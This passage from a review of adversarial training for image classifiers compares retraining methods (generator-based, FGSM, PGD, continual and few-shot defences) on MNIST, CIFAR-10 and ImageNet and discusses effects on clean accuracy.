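Without the penalty, the weight and the mean circle the robust point, where both are zero, and drift slowly outwards. Adding the penalty makes them spiral in towards that point. Small steps alone therefore do not guarantee that training settles, even in this simple case. The penalty does not guarantee it for a deep network either.

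#### Results with a generator

Hamm and Mehra trained classifiers jointly with AttNet for 100,000 iterations, both with the penalty (at a weight of 1) and without it. They then trained a new AttNet against each finished classifier. The table gives the error that this new AttNet caused.

| Dataset and budget | Plain alternation | With sensitivity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 13/255 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
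| MNIST, about 26/255 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| MNIST, about 38/255 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST, about 51/255 | 89.7% | 36.4% |
| CIFAR-10, about 6/255 | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 25.5% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 9/255 | 25.7% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, about 10/255 | 25.8% | 26.6% |

The penalty has a big advantage only at the largest MNIST budget. At 38/255 the difference is 1.4 points, or 140 of the 10,000 test images, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. On CIFAR-10 there was little room for improvement, because an undefended classifier of the same design already mislabelled 22.2% of unaltered images and the fresh generator added at most a few points to that with either method.

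Joint training by plain alternation protected the classifier from AttNet far better than training in rounds against FGSM. At 38/255 on MNIST, a fresh AttNet caused an error rate of 3.2% after joint training, compared with 88.7% after the 80 FGSM rounds. Much of that difference must come from the kind of attack used in training, because the FGSM-trained classifier had not been trained on AttNet's images.

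#### The same comparison with FGSM

A fairer comparison keeps FGSM as the attacker throughout. Hamm and Mehra also trained classifiers in small steps against FGSM, again with and without a sensitivity penalty. Here the penalty applies to the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, since FGSM has no parameters of its own. The table shows each MNIST classifier's highest error under four attacks: a fresh FGSM attack and the images from rounds 1, 2 and 80 of the earlier experiment.

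| Budget | After 80 rounds | Small steps | Small steps with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 13/255 | 11.7% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| About 26/255 | 13.1% | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| About 38/255 | 35.2% | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| About 51/255 | 68.8% | 35.5% | 22.1% |

Training in small steps worked better than training in rounds at three of the four budgets, and small steps with the penalty worked better at all four. At the two largest budgets, the fresh attack caused less than 5% error with every way of training. The advantage at those budgets was entirely on images made against other classifiers, where training in rounds had left weaknesses.

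Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. At a budget of about 6/255, the highest error was 58.8% after 40 rounds, 46.4% with small steps and 48.1% with the penalty. At about 10/255, the rounds did better, with a highest error of 42.2%, compared with 48.5% for small steps and 46.4% for the penalty. The evidence for small steps over rounds is therefore good on MNIST but inconclusive on CIFAR-10, at least for this attacker. The penalty also adds computation because it requires differentiating a gradient at every update, but Hamm and Mehra do not report training times.

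### How does current PGD-based training compare?

PGD-based training already takes small steps, because it makes new attack images for every classifier update. It needs no attacking generator, so there is no second network that could fall behind the classifier. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) still describes adversarial training as the most effective defence.

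*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a typical set-up, training for 100 epochs with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. Each batch needs ten forward-backward passes to make the attack and one to update the classifier, which is about eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

Researchers now usually test each finished classifier with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks that they run afresh each time. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results for adversarially trained classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose latest entries date from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports vision transformers that came close to the leaderboard's best figures. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

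| Classifiers | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, average | 53.44% | 32.12% | 46.69% |
| RobustBench, most robust | 75.28% | 44.78% | 62.12% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues | 74.97% | 44.07% | – |

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from training on generated images. Wu, Song and colleagues enlarged the training set with images from a diffusion model, much as Liu and Hsieh had done with a GAN. They trained the classifier using a ten-step attack and TRADES, a variant of PGD training that also penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for an image and its perturbed version.

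They tested a smaller transformer against 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy under attack was 56.9% when it was trained on only the original CIFAR-10 images, and 73.8% when it was trained on a mixture with 90% generated images, drawn from a pool of 50 million. Accuracy under attack also rose from 74% to 78% of clean accuracy, so the generated images did more than improve recognition in general. The 56.9% figure is in line with *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), where two methods using ten-step PGD and no extra data reached 55.2% and 55.8% under AutoAttack with a convolutional network.

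The best results need a lot of computation. Wu, Song and colleagues trained their largest CIFAR-10 model for 10,000 epochs on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's machine-learning chips. The run made 3.18 updates per second on batches of 1,024 images, so it took about 43 hours if an epoch covers 50,000 images, the size of the original training set. The same model reached 72.17% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained for 2,000 epochs, so training five times as long added less than three points.

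*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) calls robustness unsolved even on CIFAR-10 and cites work suggesting that scaling up current adversarial training is highly inefficient. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a study in which the gains from larger models and datasets level off near 90% accuracy under attack. Part of the remaining error comes from images the attack has changed so much that they fool people too.

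GAT, Rob-GAN and Hamm and Mehra's methods all predate AutoAttack (2020), so their published results cannot go in the same table as AutoAttack results. Their figures can also overstate robustness. At about 10/255 on CIFAR-10, a single step of FGSM reduced the accuracy of Hamm and Mehra's two jointly trained classifiers to less than 23%, although they kept roughly 74% against a fresh AttNet, which seems to match the top of the leaderboard.

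## Does retraining against one kind of attack protect against other kinds?

Retraining against one kind of attack protects unevenly against other kinds, and sometimes not at all. After 80 rounds of retraining against FGSM on MNIST, Hamm and Mehra's classifier mislabelled only 4.3% of images under a fresh FGSM attack, but 88.7% under attack by a generator with the same perturbation budget.

Attacks can differ in how they search for a perturbation or in what changes they allow. When FGSM, PGD and a generator are all limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255, they differ only in how they search. A classifier that resisted every perturbation within that limit would resist all three, so one that resists only FGSM has adapted to FGSM's way of searching. An attack that bends the image slightly can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object bright. This changes the pixel by far more than 8/255,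 so training on perturbations within the limit doesn't cover it.

*Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial images, notes that adversarial training may protect less well when the attack at test time differs from the one used in training. Results from a test with one kind of perturbation therefore may not hold for other kinds.

### FGSM and a generator with the same budget

Hamm and Mehra trained a new copy of their generator, AttNet, against each finished MNIST classifier. The table shows the resulting error rates, with a separate classifier for each budget.

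| Budget | AttNet, undefended classifier | AttNet, after 80 FGSM rounds | Fresh FGSM, after 80 FGSM rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 13/255 | 69.7% | 78.6% | 11.7% |
| About 26/255 | 99.9% | 100% | 13.1% |
| About 38/255 | 100% | 88.7% | 4.3% |
| About 51/255 | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |

At the smallest budget, the retrained classifier did worse against AttNet than the undefended one. It did better only at a budget of 38/255, where AttNet still fooled it on almost nine images in ten.

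One likely reason is that each FGSM round trains the classifier on only one extreme perturbation per image, whereas AttNet can change each pixel by any amount up to the budget. Gradient masking may also partly explain the low FGSM errors.

Training in small steps against FGSM, with the sensitivity penalty, made a large difference only at the smallest budget, where it lowered the classifier's error rate under AttNet's attack to 49.8%. At a budget of about 26/255 the error rate was still 95.6%, and at the two larger budgets AttNet fooled the classifier on every image. The weakness therefore comes from training on FGSM and not just from training in rounds.

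The reverse test uses classifiers trained against AttNet. Hamm and Mehra trained these jointly with the generator in small steps, so the test does not show what plain rounds of retraining against a generator would do. The table shows their error rates under a fresh FGSM attack.

| Dataset and budget | Undefended | AttNet training, plain alternation | AttNet training, with sensitivity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
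| MNIST, about 13/255 | 44.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| MNIST, about 26/255 | 93.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| MNIST, about 38/255 | 98.3% | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| MNIST, about 51/255 | 98.5% | 33.4% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, about 6/255 | 76.6% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, about 9/255 | 80.7% | 74.3% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10, about 10/255 | 82.3% | 77.1% | 77.5% |

On MNIST, training against the generator protected the classifiers well against FGSM, although they had never trained on FGSM images. Hamm and Mehra conclude that AttNet's perturbations partly cover those of gradient attacks. They did not run an iterative attack on these classifiers, so the low errors could also mean that FGSM's single gradient step had become a poor attack on them.

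On CIFAR-10, training against AttNet lowered the classifier's error under FGSM by only three to six percentage points, probably because AttNet was too weak an attacker. It has to produce perturbations for 3,072 pixel values through layers of 300 units. With perturbations of about 6/255, it fooled the undefended classifier on 50.4% of images, compared with 76.6% for FGSM. A classifier can learn to resist such a weak attacker and remain vulnerable to many other perturbations.

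Forty rounds of retraining against FGSM did not help much against AttNet on CIFAR-10 either. The classifier's error under AttNet fell from 50.4% to 45.4% at a perturbation size of about 6/255, but rose from 65.5% to 66.9% at about 9/255 and from 68.5% to 79.7% at about 10/255.

Training against one gradient attack can fail to protect against another, as researchers knew by 2016. An ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step attacks resisted new single-step attacks but misclassified almost every image under an iterative attack with the same perturbation limit. Protection carries over better from a stronger attack to a weaker one, as it did from PGD to FGSM in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier.

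### A learned attacker that adds noise in patches

In 2025, a study of a learned black-box attack gave a more hopeful picture. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, describe RLAB, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward. RLAB is not a generator, because it builds each adversarial image over many queries to the classifier:

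1. It divides the image into squares of 2 by 2 pixels and measures how adding a little noise to each square, or removing noise added earlier, affects the probability of the correct label.
2. The trained agent decides how many of the most sensitive squares receive noise and how many of the least useful ones lose it.
3. These steps repeat until the classifier changes its label or the attack reaches its query limit.
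4. A final pass removes noise that the attack turns out not to need.

The agent's reward is the shift in probability away from the correct label, divided by the increase in Euclidean distance from the original image. The agent therefore learns to fool the classifier with little noise.

Sarkar and colleagues compared RLAB with two attacks that involve no learning. SimBA tries small changes from a fixed set of patterns, one at a time, and keeps those that make the correct label less probable. Square Attack changes square regions at random positions.

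For each of the three attacks, they retrained a ResNet-50 for one round (five epochs) on images from that attack, then tested it on the other two. The table shows the CIFAR-10 error rates.

| Attack at test time | Retrained on SimBA | Retrained on Square Attack | Retrained on RLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | – | 99.8% | 7.8% |
| Square Attack | 55.8% | – | 51.6% |
| RLAB | 88.6% | 97.8% | – |

The classifier retrained on RLAB had an error of 7.8% under SimBA, while the one retrained on SimBA had an error of 88.6% under RLAB. Sarkar and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but it changes both the attack and the classifier, and RLAB may be the stronger attack. Under Square Attack, which neither classifier had trained on, the error was 51.6% after RLAB retraining and 55.8% after SimBA retraining, so RLAB retraining had an advantage of only about four points.

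These percentages are error rates on attacked versions of the same 1,000 test images, but the paper does not specify whether the attacks were rerun on each retrained classifier. SimBA succeeded on every image against an undefended ResNet-50, so an error of 7.8% means either that the retrained classifier resisted a new SimBA attack well or that the images came from an attack on an earlier classifier.

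In the same test on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects, the classifier retrained on Square Attack had an error of 2.2% under SimBA, compared with 99.8% on CIFAR-10. The paper does not explain the difference. The cross-test results also omit each classifier's error before retraining and its error under the attack it was trained on, so readers cannot tell how much of the protection came from retraining.

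A separate test measured error on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The ResNet-50 retrained with RLAB had an error six points higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. With AugMix, the best of three comparison methods, the error was 13 points higher. RLAB used random noise to distort its images, so some of this benefit may come from their similarity to the noisy test images.

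### Attacks that allow different changes

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Sihui Dai and colleagues measured how well adversarial training protects against attacks outside the perturbation limit used in training. One CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on PGD attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. It classified 51.0% of images correctly under strong attacks with the same limit, and 59.4% under attacks limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. It classified only 6.3% correctly under StAdv, which bends the image by moving pixels slightly.

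Protection carried over better to some other changes. The same classifier got 56.3% of images right under ReColor, which shifts an image's colours in a consistent way. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works best on each image, and the classifier got only 1.3% of images right under every one of the twelve attacks tested.

A defender who knows several attacks in advance can train on all of them. Hamm and Mehra suggested choosing the classifier's parameters u to minimise the error under the worst attack on a list:

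$$\min_u \max\{f(u,z_1(u)),\ldots,f(u,z_m(u))\}$$

Each zᵢ(u) is one kind of attack, made against the current classifier. This method was left for future work because it needs so much computation. Dai and colleagues tested a similar method that runs every known attack on each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. With four attacks on CIFAR-10, training took 61 hours. The resulting classifier got 37.4% of images right under all four.

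### What happens when new kinds of attack arrive one by one?

A defender may instead learn of a new kind of attack after the classifier is in use. Dai and colleagues study continual robust training, in which the defender trains the classifier against one attack, then briefly fine-tunes it whenever another appears.

Fine-tuning on the newest attack alone can destroy protection against earlier ones. The sequence in the table starts with attacks limited in Euclidean distance, then adds StAdv, then attacks that can change each pixel by at most 8/255, and finally ReColor. Each figure is accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the last column counts only images the classifier got right under all four attacks. The lower half of the table shows results when a penalty is added to the training.

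| Penalty | Newest attack | Euclidean | StAdv | Pixel budget | ReColor | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Euclidean | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| No | StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| No | Pixel budget | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| No | ReColor | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Yes | Euclidean | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
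| Yes | StAdv | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% | 21.1% |
| Yes | Pixel budget | 69.2% | 47.3% | 42.1% | 68.6% | 36.6% |
| Yes | ReColor | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |

Without the penalty, fine-tuning on StAdv cut accuracy under Euclidean attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. Fine-tuning on pixel-budget attacks then raised it to 70.5%, although that stage included no Euclidean attacks, so the two kinds of attack evidently have much in common. StAdv has little in common with either, and accuracy under it fell from 54.5% to 11.2% and then to 3.9%.

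Forgetting occurs even between rounds of a single attack, as it did with FGSM on MNIST. When the new attack is of a different kind, defending against it may also require changes to the classifier that weaken the earlier defence.

#### Limiting how far attacks move the outputs

The penalty comes from a bound on the difference between a classifier's losses under two attacks. Let h(x) be the list of scores that the network gives the classes before converting them to probabilities. Suppose attack A may turn an image x into anything in the set A(x), and attack B into anything in B(x). For n sample images, Dai and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

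$$\mathcal{L}_A-\mathcal{L}_B\le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in A(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2\Big)+D$$

The left side is the difference between the average losses under the two attacks. On the right, each maximum is the furthest an attack can move the scores for an image. M is the most the loss can change when the scores move by one unit, and D accounts for the finite sample.

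The bound holds because two attacks that each move the scores only slightly from those of the unaltered image must produce similar scores, and therefore similar losses. Suppose M is 1 and the attacks can move the scores by 0.3 and 0.5 on average. The losses then differ by at most 0.8 plus D. With 10,000 images, a loss that never exceeds 1, and 95% confidence, D is about 0.014.

The penalty is one of these maxima, computed for the attack in use and averaged over the training images. The defender multiplies this penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the training loss. The method resembles TRADES but measures the Euclidean distance between the scores.

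The bound is a good reason to try the penalty but does not guarantee robustness. The penalty reduces how far the scores move under the attack used in training, but a new attack may still move them a long way. The bound also limits only the difference between two losses, both of which could be high. The proof also requires a loss with an upper limit and a limited rate of change. Cross-entropy has no general upper limit, and the error rate jumps from 0 to 1 when the label changes.

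In the experiment, the penalty helped most before the classifier had seen the other attacks. When the classifier had trained only on Euclidean attacks, the penalty raised its accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2%. In a wider test with twelve attacks, a weaker penalty raised the average accuracy of a classifier trained on Euclidean attacks from 44.3% to 48.9%. The share of images that classifier got right under all twelve attacks rose only from 0.1% to 5.9%.

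#### Rehearsing earlier attacks

The penalty did not stop the forgetting. The share of images that the penalised classifier got right under all four attacks fell from 31.3% before any fine-tuning to 19.2% after three stages of fine-tuning on the newest attack.

Including earlier attacks in the fine-tuning worked better. One version picks a single known attack for each batch, choosing those with high loss more often. It reached 29.4% under all four attacks without the penalty and 34.9% with it. A second version trains on the worst known attack for each image and reached 36.0% without the penalty. Its last stage took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for the first version with the penalty.

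The whole sequence with mixed attacks and the penalty took 27 hours, less than half the time needed to train from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image. The resulting model had higher average accuracy over the four attacks (58.9% against 54.2%), but it classified fewer images correctly under all four (34.9% against 37.4%). Training from scratch gave better results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Continual training is therefore mainly useful for responding quickly to a new attack.

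Dai and colleagues create each training attack against the current classifier, then create new attacks against the finished classifier for the test. They use the full AutoAttack set for the Euclidean and pixel-budget attacks in the four-attack sequence. Their figures therefore measure accuracy under new attacks, although none of the attacks comes from a generator.

### Adapting with few stored images

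Fine-tuning on old attacks is easy if the defender can run them again. A defender who has only intercepted images would have to store them, and may not have many. Three other methods replace stored images with summaries of the classifier's internal features.

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a second network to handle attacked images. A small third network sets how much weight each gets for a given image. The method, CAD, first trains the second network on a full set of PGD images. For every later attack, it needs only ten correctly labelled attack images per class, or 100 in total on CIFAR-10.

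CAD gives each attack its own set of classes. If "cat" is class 3 of 10, a cat altered by the second new attack becomes class 23. The final answer is the remainder after dividing by 10, so 23 becomes 3. Training adds the new classes while keeping the network's feature layers fixed. To help the network keep recognizing earlier classes, CAD stores the average feature vector for each class under each attack and includes these averages in later training.

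On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CAD correctly classified 82% to 84% of images under nine closely related gradient attacks and 88.1% of unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, where the sequence included more varied attacks, average accuracy over the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% after the first to 78.2% after the ninth. By the end of the sequence, a simple version without CAD's safeguards mislabelled more than half the images from two earlier attacks.

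CAD's average accuracy on four attacks it had not trained on also rose, from 71.9% to 77.0% after four stages of adaptation. With a long sequence of simulated attacks, it levelled off at about 89%. Wang, Ling and colleagues suggest that a defence could eventually need no more updates, but the four unseen attacks were all closely related to those in the training sequence.

All these attacks target the original, undefended classifier. The attacker knows the classifier's design and training data but not that a defence exists. The tests therefore measure how well CAD recognises images made to fool a different system. An attacker who knew about CAD could attack all three networks together.

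#### Choosing a defence for each image

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) adds small trainable modules, called experts, to a pretrained vision transformer whose parameters stay fixed. For each new attack, the method (DDeR) adds a router, a single layer that determines how to combine the experts' outputs. Another network selects a router based on the incoming image.

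That selecting network must learn to distinguish the attacks without access to old images, so DDeR stores the mean and covariance of the image features for each past attack, then draws artificial features with the same statistics. It also keeps some earlier expert parameters and averages them with the new ones. Unlike CAD, it trains on an attacked version of the full training set for each attack.

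After a sequence of five attacks on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, DDeR's accuracy was 67.4% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, 68.5% under AutoAttack and 70.3% on unaltered images. SSEAT, the best of the other continual training methods compared, reached 57.4%, 59.4% and 61.0% respectively.

DDeR's figures are surprisingly high. The most robust ImageNet classifier on RobustBench classified 62.1% of images correctly under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. Under PGD with twice that budget, DDeR's accuracy was only three points lower than on clean images. The paper describes making a set of training and test images for each attack but does not state which classifier the attacks targeted. If they targeted an undefended network, the results do not show how well DDeR would withstand direct attacks on its routers and experts.

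#### Ten images per class

In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train continually on small numbers of attack images. Their method pushes ordinary images away from the boundaries between classes and balances training across different attacks. To rehearse earlier attacks, it represents their features as a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. According to the paper's supplement, features drawn from these mixtures were closer to those of real attack images than features drawn from a single cluster.

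With ten images per class for each of ten attacks on ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy was between 24.9% and 28.3%, depending on the attack. That was low, though two to six percentage points better than the best comparison method for each attack. SSEAT, which had reached 55% to 58% on a sequence of seven attacks with full training data, got only 20% to 23% here. The longer sequence may explain part of that drop, but the shortage of images probably explains more.

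The table compares what each method needs. Only continual robust training clearly makes its attacks again as the defence changes.

| Method | What it keeps from earlier attacks | Images for each new attack | Attacks rebuilt against the updated defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual robust training, with rehearsal | The attack algorithms | Full training set, attacked again during training | Yes |
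| CAD | One average feature list per class and attack | 10 per class | No |
| DDeR | Feature means and covariances, and some expert parameters | Attacked version of the full training set | Not stated |
| Few-shot method | Gaussian mixtures of features | 10 per class in the main supplementary tests | Not stated; each stage uses a fixed attack method |

This difference makes the accuracy figures hard to rank. CAD reached more than 80% with ten images per class, while the few-shot method stayed below 30%. But CAD was tested on attacks against an undefended classifier and had a tenth as many classes to distinguish.

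The supplement to *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* suggests replacing the fixed attack at each stage with one that learns, but leaves this to future research. The researchers expect to need a separate learned attacker for each kind of attack, because each kind has different settings to optimise. A generator retrained at every stage could be the attacker for pixel perturbations, but bending or recolouring an image would need a generator with a different kind of output.

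## What does retraining do to accuracy on ordinary images?

Clean accuracy can rise, stay the same or fall after retraining. In most of the retraining experiments it changed by less than two percentage points, while training that actually makes a classifier resistant to PGD lowers it by about eight points on CIFAR-10. The change depends largely on how closely the attack images resemble correctly labelled real ones, and on how much useful information the classifier must stop using to resist the attack.

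### A rise on MNIST

Before any retraining, Hamm and Mehra's MNIST classifier mislabelled 2.6% of ordinary test images. One round of retraining against FGSM cut the error to between 0.8% and 1.0%, depending on the attack's perturbation budget. After 80 rounds it was 0.7% or 0.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from the first round.

Much of that gain may have come from extra training alone. The experiment has no control in which the classifier trains for the same number of additional steps on ordinary images. The original classifier had already made about 107 passes through the training set, which suggests that its training was not simply cut short. But an error of 2.6% is high for MNIST, and a classifier that weak can improve for many reasons. The classifier that Nguyen, Wang and Sinha attacked with their generator had an error of only 0.55% before the attack.

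In Yao's study of AI-made images, adversarial retraining raised clean accuracy by 30 points, but retraining on ordinary images alone raised it by 35. Without that control, the attack images would have seemed to improve clean accuracy, when they reduced the gain by about five points.

### Almost no change on CIFAR-10

Thakur and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 classifier on all the original images plus a varying number of GAP images. Clean accuracy was 92.37% at the start.

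| GAP images added | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.25% |
| 25,000 | 92.4% |
| 12,500 | 91.5% |
| 9,000 | 90.52% |

After retraining on 50,000 attack images, the classifier made only 12 more errors on the 10,000 test images. The classifier can probably learn to ignore a universal perturbation without losing anything useful.

The larger drop with 9,000 images is puzzling, because fewer attack images should do less harm. One possible reason is that a smaller training set gives the classifier fewer updates in the same number of passes, so it has less chance to converge. Thakur and colleagues do not explain the drop or report repeated runs. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy stayed between 72% and 72.4% whether they added 25,000 or 100,000 attack images.

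### Gains from generated changes of style and detail

*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that slightly raised accuracy on ordinary images. The method searches the controls of StyleGAN, a GAN that builds an image from coarse structure to fine detail. It is unrelated to Lee and colleagues' similarly named Generative Adversarial Trainer.

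StyleGAN has two sets of controls. The style variables s set the image's content and appearance. In pictures of bedrooms, for example, the early layers set the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers set the furniture, and the last layers set the colours and materials. The noise variables n add small random details.

1. StyleGAN draws random values for s and n and generates an image g(s, n).
2. The attacker finds ℓ, the class that the classifier F considers least likely for this image.
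3. The attacker changes the style variables, the noise variables or both, in the direction that makes ℓ more probable:

$$s \leftarrow s-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(F(g(s,n)),\ell)\big),\qquad n \leftarrow n-\delta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_n L(F(g(s,n)),\ell)\big)$$

4. Step 3 repeats until the classifier changes its label. If that takes too long, with a cut-off of ten steps, the image is not used.
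5. The classifier trains on equal numbers of clean and attack images.

The update resembles FGSM, but it adjusts StyleGAN's controls instead of pixels. Each attack changes only a small group of neighbouring layers, which makes the images more varied. StyleGAN's parameters stay fixed, but the attack images change as the classifier learns.

The table gives accuracy before and after this training. The original classifiers got none of the attack images right.

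| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attack images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (ten kinds of scene) | 88.9% | 89.5% | 78.4% |
| CelebA-HQ (gender of faces) | 95.7% | 96.2% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 76.4% |

Retraining also improved accuracy on photographs from another source. A classifier trained on LSUN to tell cars from cats improved from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet. With a different generator, the method raised accuracy on unaltered images from 67.9% to 69.1% in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel.

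These gains are small but consistent. It is unclear whether the attack itself causes them, because Poursaeed and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained on unaltered StyleGAN images. Those images might help simply as extra training data, as diffusion-model images do in PGD training.

The labels were reliable. Three online workers labelled each of 4,800 LSUN attack images, and their majority vote matched the intended class for 99.2% of the images. The rate was 99.7% for changes to the noise variables and 98.7% for changes to style. The style changes sometimes made an image unrecognisable.

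#### Attacks not used in training

Poursaeed and colleagues then compared their LSUN classifier with five others, each trained on a different attack or in a different way. One was trained on a perceptual attack, which limits how different the attacked image can look from the original, as measured by a neural network's features. Another was trained with AdvProp, which uses both attacked and ordinary images but gives each kind its own normalisation layers to rescale the features inside the network.

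| Training | No attack | Style and noise | PGD | Bending | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and noise | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 7.8% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% |
| Bending | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
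| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

The new method averaged 42.1% accuracy on attacks it had not trained on, and the paper reports 36.5% for perceptual training, the next best method. The comparison is uneven because only the second average includes the new style and noise attack. On PGD, bending and recolouring, which neither classifier trained on, the new method averaged 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%. The difference was larger on clean images, where the new method's accuracy was 17 points higher.

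An accuracy of 39.4% under PGD is surprisingly high for a classifier that never trained on pixel-limited perturbations. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, would help check for gradient masking. The paper does not specify whether the 78.4% comes from a new search against the retrained classifier.

### When generated images do harm

Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on Song and colleagues' whole-image attack, which searches a fixed generator's inputs, lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.4% on house numbers, from 98.0% to 96.9% on faces, and from 99.5% to 98.2% on MNIST, where the error rate more than tripled.

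They blame poor image quality. The search needs two classifiers to disagree about an image, which favours odd-looking ones. Wrong labels are another likely cause, since people rejected 9% to 16% of Song and colleagues' images in most of the original tests, compared with under 1% of the StyleGAN images. The generators and most of the datasets also differ, so the comparison does not separate the two causes.

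In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) explain why the effect of retraining depends on whether the adversarial images are realistic. They treat realistic images as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. An adversarial image on this surface could appear in an ordinary test set, so mislabelling it is an ordinary error, and training on such images improves clean accuracy. Pixel perturbations usually move an image off the surface. When Stutz and colleagues moved perturbed letters back to the nearest realistic image, they almost always recovered the original letter. Training on perturbed images therefore teaches the classifier about inputs it would not normally receive.

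An invented example shows how wrong labels do damage. Suppose a training set has 6,000 real 8s, and a generator adds 6,000 images meant to be 3s. A fifth of these, or 1,200, look like 8s, but the defender labels them "3". Suppose too that all 1,200 have a gap in the left side, as do 300 of the real 8s.

| Images that look like 8s | Labelled "8" | Labelled "3" | Share labelled "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
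| With a gap | 300 | 1,200 | 80% |
| Without a gap | 5,700 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 6,000 | 1,200 | 17% |

The large majority of 8s in the training set are still labeled correctly, but most 8s with a gap are mislabeled, so the classifier learns to call them 3s. If 5% of the 8s in the test set have a gap and a tenth of all digits are 8s, clean accuracy falls by half a percentage point. The harm would be smaller if the generator's mistakes were spread over many styles, but an attack tends to concentrate them because it searches for images that the classifier does not assign to the intended class.

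Retraining can lower accuracy on ordinary images even when the training labels are correct. The *Supplementary Material* to the StyleGAN paper describes training on pixel perturbations from a weak version of FGSM with at most two or five steps. Accuracy on LSUN fell from 88.9% to 88.4% with two steps and to 87.8% with five. The perturbed images kept their originals' labels, so something other than mislabeling must have caused the loss.

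### Giving up useful but fragile features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that a robust classifier may have to ignore patterns that help it classify ordinary images. Their model, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, resembles Balcan and colleagues' linear model.

Suppose the strong feature matches the class 95% of the time, and there are also 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in class +1 and −0.03 in class −1, and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

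An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change the means of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. This lowers the accuracy of a classifier that averages those features from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the shift hardly changes it, and a classifier that uses it alone gets 95% with or without the attack. This classifier is more robust, but without an attack it is almost five points less accurate than the one that averages the weak features.

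No cleverer classifier can avoid the conflict. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is e, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

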